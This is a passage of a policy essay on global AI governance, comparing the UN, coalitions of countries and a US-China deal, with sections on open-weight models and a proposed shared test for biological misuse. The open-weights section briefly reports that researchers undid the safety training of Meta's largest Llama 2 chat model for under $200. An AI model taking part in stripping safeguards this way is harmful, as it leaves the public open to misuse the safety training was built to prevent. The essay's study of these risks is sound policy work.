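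The nuclear bargain has lasted, but it has not satisfied many of the states without nuclear weapons. Almost every country has joined the treaty, members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps poorer members use nuclear technology in cancer treatment, farming and water management. But only about two dozen of the roughly 185 members without nuclear weapons operate nuclear power stations, and the main exporters have restricted sales of sensitive equipment since the 1970s. In 2008 those exporters agreed to trade with India, which had built nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty, so members that had kept their side of the bargain had reason to question what they had gained from it.

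Disarmament has caused more anger. The world's stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to around 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers are modernising their weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI bargain would cause similar resentment if the United States and China inspected everyone else and exempted themselves. It would also need to set amounts and dates for the help it promised, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms, "facilitate" and "good faith", are hard to enforce.

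### Open weights and misuse

Open-weight models offer poorer countries the most secure access to AI, but they are also the hardest to keep from people who would misuse them. Supporters argue that a government can run such a model on its own machines, so patients' records stay in the country and no foreign company can raise the price or switch it off. Local engineers can adapt it to a language with too few speakers to interest a large developer, and independent researchers can examine it for flaws. Supporters also fear that if a few companies control all the best models, those companies and their governments will have power over everyone else, and that this power might last much longer than the harm from any single misuse.

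Opponents reply that people can remove the safeguards on an open model. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The developer also can't see how people use their copies. The Panel rates the ability of open-weight developers to limit misuse as "almost none", although it also calls the current safeguards on closed models insufficient. Poorer countries could suffer most from misuse, because they have fewer people and less money to deal with attacks. Open models therefore bring them risks as well as access.

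How serious this is depends on what a model can do for its most dangerous users. If one person in ten million wanted to kill on a large scale, a model with 100 million users would have ten such people among them. A model that translates farming advice would not help them do it, but if a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, one success could outweigh the benefits to everyone else.

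Supporters of openness reply that a new model should be compared with what criminals can already do. If a search engine or an older model gives the same help, withholding the new one protects nobody. This is a good answer for many present models, but it becomes weaker with each model that can do something new.

Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge before training. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered biological threat material out of a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, but it could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. Filtering is less suitable for cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority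 countries* suggests shared patents and open licences with safeguards. Such licences can restrain companies that have reputations and assets to lose, but not criminals.

Much of what poorer countries need does not require a dangerous model. For example, a program that reads eye scans cannot help anyone attack a power grid, so governments can share it freely. The Panel's November brief similarly says that countries can avoid many of AI's risks by developing narrow systems or adapting open models. The dispute over open weights is therefore mainly about the most capable general-purpose models.

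However, defenders everywhere need some of those models' abilities, so access cannot be limited to their makers. In 2026 developers limited their strongest models for finding software flaws to selected organisations and partners. Mozilla's bug fixes benefited everyone who uses Firefox, but they did not protect a Kenyan bank's own payment software. A safeguards agreement could give national cybersecurity teams in poorer countries supervised access to such models, with their activity logged and the developer able to stop misuse. The teams would then get protection before criminals had an open model that could find the same flaws.

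## Who should build the framework: the UN, coalitions of countries, or the United States and China?

All UN members could write the rules together, a coalition of willing countries could start without the rest, or the United States and China could settle the main points between themselves. The Center on International Cooperation saw movement on all three routes when leaders met for the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Debate, compared with five in 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Mentioning AI doesn't commit a government to anything, but these figures are strong evidence that most governments have noticed it.

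### Positions at the Security Council

As president of the Security Council in September, France convened a briefing on frontier AI on the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

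The table summarises what six governments asked for. Its sources are ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story; The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026); and Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

| Country | What its representative wanted | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| France | Rules written within the UN, and a global mechanism to govern AI | UN |
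| Liberia | Council action before a disaster, with neither too much regulation nor too little | UN |
| Britain | A single set of global safety standards, discussed in the G20 | A large group that includes both AI powers |
| China | Open-source cooperation, free choice of technology, public oversight of companies | UN, alongside WAICO |
| Russia | Controls that each state sets for itself, and talks between governments by consensus | UN, without binding powers |
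| United States | No new structure for global governance | Partnerships and direct talks |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In a speech to the General Assembly a day earlier, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

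American officials object to international authority more than to cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working with other countries on some security threats, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a US policy of setting standards in practice by exporting American technology, so that countries that buy the chips and models adopt the standards that come with them.

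China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against major powers that seek "digital hegemony". He also opposed "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and forcing other countries to take sides. This position suits China's companies, which lead in open-weight models and would lose customers if a Western bloc refused to use those models. Fu also called for companies to accept public oversight, which could appeal to European governments, but "public" might mean a national regulator in Beijing or an international inspector.

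The EU and India did not take part in the talks. The EU already has binding rules for frontier developers, and the president of the European Commission signed Finland's September call, so the EU supports the coalition route but has not given up on the UN. India has joined neither WAICO nor the network of testing institutes. It hosted the New Delhi summit and was one of five partner countries at the G7 summit in Évian, France, where leaders discussed incident sharing and AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty gave five countries privileges that it denied to the rest. India would probably object to an AI treaty with two classes of member for the same reason.

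African governments have divided their support among several initiatives. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, told the Council that it could not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence. South Africa and Zambia have joined WAICO, Kenya belongs to the testing network, and Kenya and Egypt were partners at Évian. This is sensible for countries that want technology from every supplier, but it gives them less influence than they would have as a bloc of more than 50 votes.

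### The UN

Every country has a vote in the General Assembly, including the 118 that belonged to none of the main AI initiatives in 2024. Their support can make rules easier to enforce. Stopping chip smuggling, for example, requires customs officers in ports far from any AI laboratory, and governments are more likely to enforce a rule they helped to write. António Guterres wants the UN to work towards a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

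The UN's main weakness is that the inclusiveness that gives it legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder, a problem the Center on International Cooperation identifies in the Global Dialogue. If each of 193 members independently had a 1% chance of blocking a text, the text would survive about 14% of the time. In a group of 12 with the same odds, it would survive 89% of the time.

UN members can get around a blocked consensus by voting. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. The treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. But a vote cannot make a country join. Russia stayed out, and the United States signed but never ratified. China abstained in the vote and joined seven years later.

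The Security Council can act faster and bind every UN member. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. No national parliament had to ratify it. A similar resolution could require states to stop people from using AI to make such weapons. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto it, and many other states would resent 15 governments making law for the rest. Wang's *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges* notes that the Council's structure has not changed since 1965 and that vetoes and rivalries often paralyse it.

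The United States distrusts even the UN's weaker AI bodies. When it voted against the Scientific Panel, its diplomat Lauren Lovelace said her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to Newsday. The Panel has no such authority, and America's allies voted for it. In New Delhi the same month, Michael Kratsios accused the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The United States therefore looks likely to veto anything at the UN that resembles a regulator, but is less certain to veto a narrow measure against terrorists.

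### Coalitions of willing countries

Tharman bases his case for coalitions on trade, and the Pacific pact he mentioned at Davos supports it better than he explained. Larger countries adopted rules that a few small ones had written, and the rules survived when the largest economy left. The pact began in 2005 as an agreement among Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. The United States and others joined talks to expand it, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2017. The remaining 11 countries kept most of the text and signed it in 2018, and Britain joined in 2024.

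Leaders can also form a coalition quickly. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney about a joint plan for AI rules, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, then published the paper behind the September call. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates banking rules but cannot enforce them. On 9 November Canada published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), in which governments affirmed a common responsibility to build AI that is safe and "widely available to all".

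But the trade precedent makes a coalition on AI look more promising than it is. Eleven countries that cut tariffs on each other's goods gain from it even if the United States stays out. If the same 11 agreed to test frontier models before release, they would have few models to test. Leicht is harsher about the middle powers, countries that matter in diplomacy but do not lead in AI. He wrote in early 2025 that they had neither leverage over the United States and China nor better expertise, and that the two leaders would see any plan from them as an attempt to catch up.

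Middle powers have more leverage than he suggests. The Netherlands, one of the September signatories (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026), is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The EU has a market that AI companies want. But withholding either would hurt Europe too, because ASML would lose sales and European businesses would lose access to the models they use. Washington can also control the American parts in ASML's machines. Middle powers can more easily use their position to insist on a say in the rules than to force others to accept them.

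Coalitions can also become rival blocs. Among the 15 AI arrangements that Guey and colleagues studied, those that select members by shared values, such as the G7 process and the Council of Europe convention, are also the ones that emphasise rights and safety. WAICO has no such test for members and puts development first. Guey and colleagues see it as a case of "competitive regime creation", in which states that dislike the existing rules set up another institution to contest them. Countries may then join a bloc for its money or technology and accept its safety rules, whether strict or lax.

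Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a coalition of democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that he compares AI to nuclear weapons but largely ignores the institutional lesson of the nuclear age. The objection is strong because the most important nuclear agreements were between enemies. Such a coalition could coordinate companies in its member countries, but it would give China no reason to restrain its own developers and might persuade Beijing that the coalition's aim was to contain China.

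### A deal between the United States and China

American and Chinese developers do most frontier AI work, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of it with only two signatures. Each government keeps racing because it fears the other will pull ahead, and an agreement between them would address that fear directly, which assurances from other countries could not do.

A deal between two governments can collapse quickly over an unrelated dispute. China suspended several channels of communication with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement would be vulnerable to the same kind of dispute, and to the results of American elections.

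The history of biological weapons shows that two powers can achieve a lot together, but that their agreement may be worth little without checks. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to ban these weapons. The General Assembly endorsed the text that December, and it became the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty had no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history until the early 1990s.

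An AI deal between the United States and China would affect other countries without giving them a say in it. The two might, for example, agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions but ignore fraud in Swahili, or exempt their own armed forces from limits they demanded of everyone else. Still, few governments would prefer no agreement at all. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that countries that compete and "don't always like each other very much" have cooperated before when faced with a powerful technology, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

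### What the companies want

Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, all asked the Council for common or stronger standards. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed a narrow agreement that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and asked for shared measures of capability and risk, and secure channels for reporting weaknesses.

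Unlike them, Delangue thought the greatest risk was that powerful AI would be unevenly shared, which would favour attackers over defenders and leave most companies and countries dependent on a few others. He therefore wanted more open-source AI and suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents do. Each speaker's proposal suits their business. Hugging Face hosts open models, while large developers of closed models can afford tests that might put a smaller rival out of business. These interests are a reason to check the proposals, but a company can still be right about a rule that benefits it.

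Negotiators will need help from AI companies' engineers, because few officials have run a frontier model. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent. Governments decided what to ban, while American chemical manufacturers advised on the inspection rules and opened plants for trial inspections, which helped show that inspectors could work without learning trade secrets.

An international AI body should let companies attend as observers but not vote, as the UN's aviation agency does with airlines. The International Labour Organization gives employers and workers half the votes between them, but that model suits AI less well. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an industry vote would let them help set the limits on their own products, and no equally organised group represents the people who bear the risk. Russia's demand for talks between governments alone goes too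 far the other way, because it would exclude the people who know how the tests work.

### One agency or many

Scholars disagree about whether one central agency should govern AI or whether a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, could do so. A 2020 study by Cihon and colleagues, as summarised by Guey and colleagues, found that scattered institutions have drawbacks but also benefits, because competing bodies can experiment and adapt.

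One drawback is forum shopping, in which a state or company takes an issue to whichever body is likely to give the answer it wants. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries were losing arguments about patents and copyright at the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries had a majority. They moved the subject into trade talks, where they could offer market access in return, and got much stricter rules. Similarly, a developer that disliked one AI body's safety test could look for a body with an easier test, unless importing countries refused to recognise the easier one.

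Dividing governance among several forums also leaves gaps. The Global Dialogue, the Council of Europe convention and the EU's AI Act all exclude military AI. Each exemption made agreement easier, and each set of negotiators could assume that another forum would handle the subject. The talks on autonomous weapons cover only part of military AI. Oweke argues in *Who is accountable when AI goes global* that the patchwork of standards can create or worsen harm across borders, and that a central coordinating mechanism could help.

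A single agency would have a clear duty to fill such gaps, but it would also be a single point of failure. One member could disable it, as happened to a central institution at the WTO. An agency responsible for everything from school chatbots to pathogens would need an unusually wide range of experts. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, thinks one body is unlikely to handle such different problems well, and would have the UN update its existing institutions instead. Aviation regulators already know how to certify an autopilot, and health regulators know how to run a clinical trial.

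Today's AI institutions have many of the drawbacks of a scattered system without all its benefits. According to Guey and colleagues, a 2025 study by Geith and colleagues coded more than a hundred AI institutions and found them concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised. Competition among bodies is useful if they try different methods or do different jobs, but if they all publish similar principles, the same jobs remain undone.

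Oweke and Nabil disagree less than they seem to, because a coordinator would not have to replace the specialists. Some standards work only if everyone shares them, such as the definition of an incident or the scale testers use to grade dangerous models. Rules for medical software or hiring can differ between bodies and countries, so it would make sense to centralise only the shared standards.

### A common test for biological misuse

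Testing whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons is a good task for comparing the three routes. The task is narrow, the harm from such weapons would be global, and even the current American government has shown interest in the subject. In September 2025, Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and left room for a UN role, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

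A thorough test might have two parts. Testers would first ask the model expert questions. They would then give untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, let half use the model and half use only a search engine, and compare the results. The questions must stay secret because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, and because a list of the hardest steps would help an attacker.

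The laboratory part needs many volunteers. If 5% succeed with a search engine and 15% with the model, testers need about 140 people in each group, or 280 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. An institute with only 56 volunteers could reliably detect the model's help only if it raised success from 5% to about a third. Five such institutes could detect the smaller effect together, but only if they all ran the same test.

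The UN would have difficulty with both secrecy and speed. Almost every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, so a definition of dangerous help from its members could have great legitimacy. But they decide by consensus, and their last attempt to agree on inspections lasted from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. No government would share the secret questions with nearly 190 others. The UN would be better suited to the public parts of the test. The International Telecommunication Union adopted a standard for benchmarking general-purpose models in March 2025, and its backers are turning it into a testing system, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI*. Such a standard could settle how laboratories run a test and report the result.

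The network of testing institutes could probably finish a first version soonest. Its ten members already run joint tests, include the United States, and are few enough to keep a set of test questions secret. Testing a model also doesn't commit anyone to restricting it, which should make the work easier for the United States to accept. China's absence matters less here than elsewhere, because the institutes can download Chinese open-weight models and test them without permission. But they can do this only after release, so they could not stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model.

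Washington and Beijing could have that effect if each required its own companies to pass the test before release. Each could write its own secret questions without sharing them, and the two could agree on the laboratory task, the number of volunteers and the result that counts as a failure. Even this would be difficult, because American officials have questioned for years whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention, and each government would worry that its questions revealed what its own specialists know. A deal would also not cover developers in France or the Gulf, and a laboratory in Lagos could not tell whether the two governments had applied the test honestly.

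| Route | What it could do best | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Define the danger, publish testing standards, oblige all states to act | Speed, and a safe place for secret questions |
| Coalition | Write the test and try it out | Power over Chinese releases |
| United States and China | Make most frontier developers take it | Trust from other countries, and protection against a quarrel |

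### Joining the routes

The three routes can follow one another. The institutes could write the test, American and Chinese specialists could compare it with China's own methods, and the UN could then open the result to everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention went from American and Soviet drafts to the General Assembly in four months.

The international rules against money laundering show that a small group's standards can spread widely. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and it issued 40 recommendations a year later. It now has 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks become wary of countries it publicly lists as weak performers. Most of those governments had no vote on the rules. A coalition on AI that copied this method would get results, but it would also confirm Fu Cong's complaint about cliques.

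Coalition rules therefore need a fair way for other countries to join. Under the Pacific trade pact, a country can join only if every member agrees. China applied in 2021, and four years later the members had still not opened talks with it. Under an agreement on safety testing, a country should be able to join once it meets published conditions, such as having a secure laboratory and independent inspectors, without needing the existing members' approval. New members should also have a vote when the rules next change. Poorer countries would need money for the laboratory, because otherwise the conditions would exclude them.

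Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes UN diplomats' plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", proposed in Geneva. Smaller coalitions would pursue shared priorities, and the UN would link their work without becoming a regulator. This would avoid the global authority that Kratsios rejects, although American officials have criticised the Dialogue even in its present form. The plan would do little by itself to make anyone comply.

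Governments have three chances to try a combined approach in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May. Britain leads the G20, whose members include the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention must also hold their next review conference by the end of the year, and they could take up a test there that the institutes had already tried.
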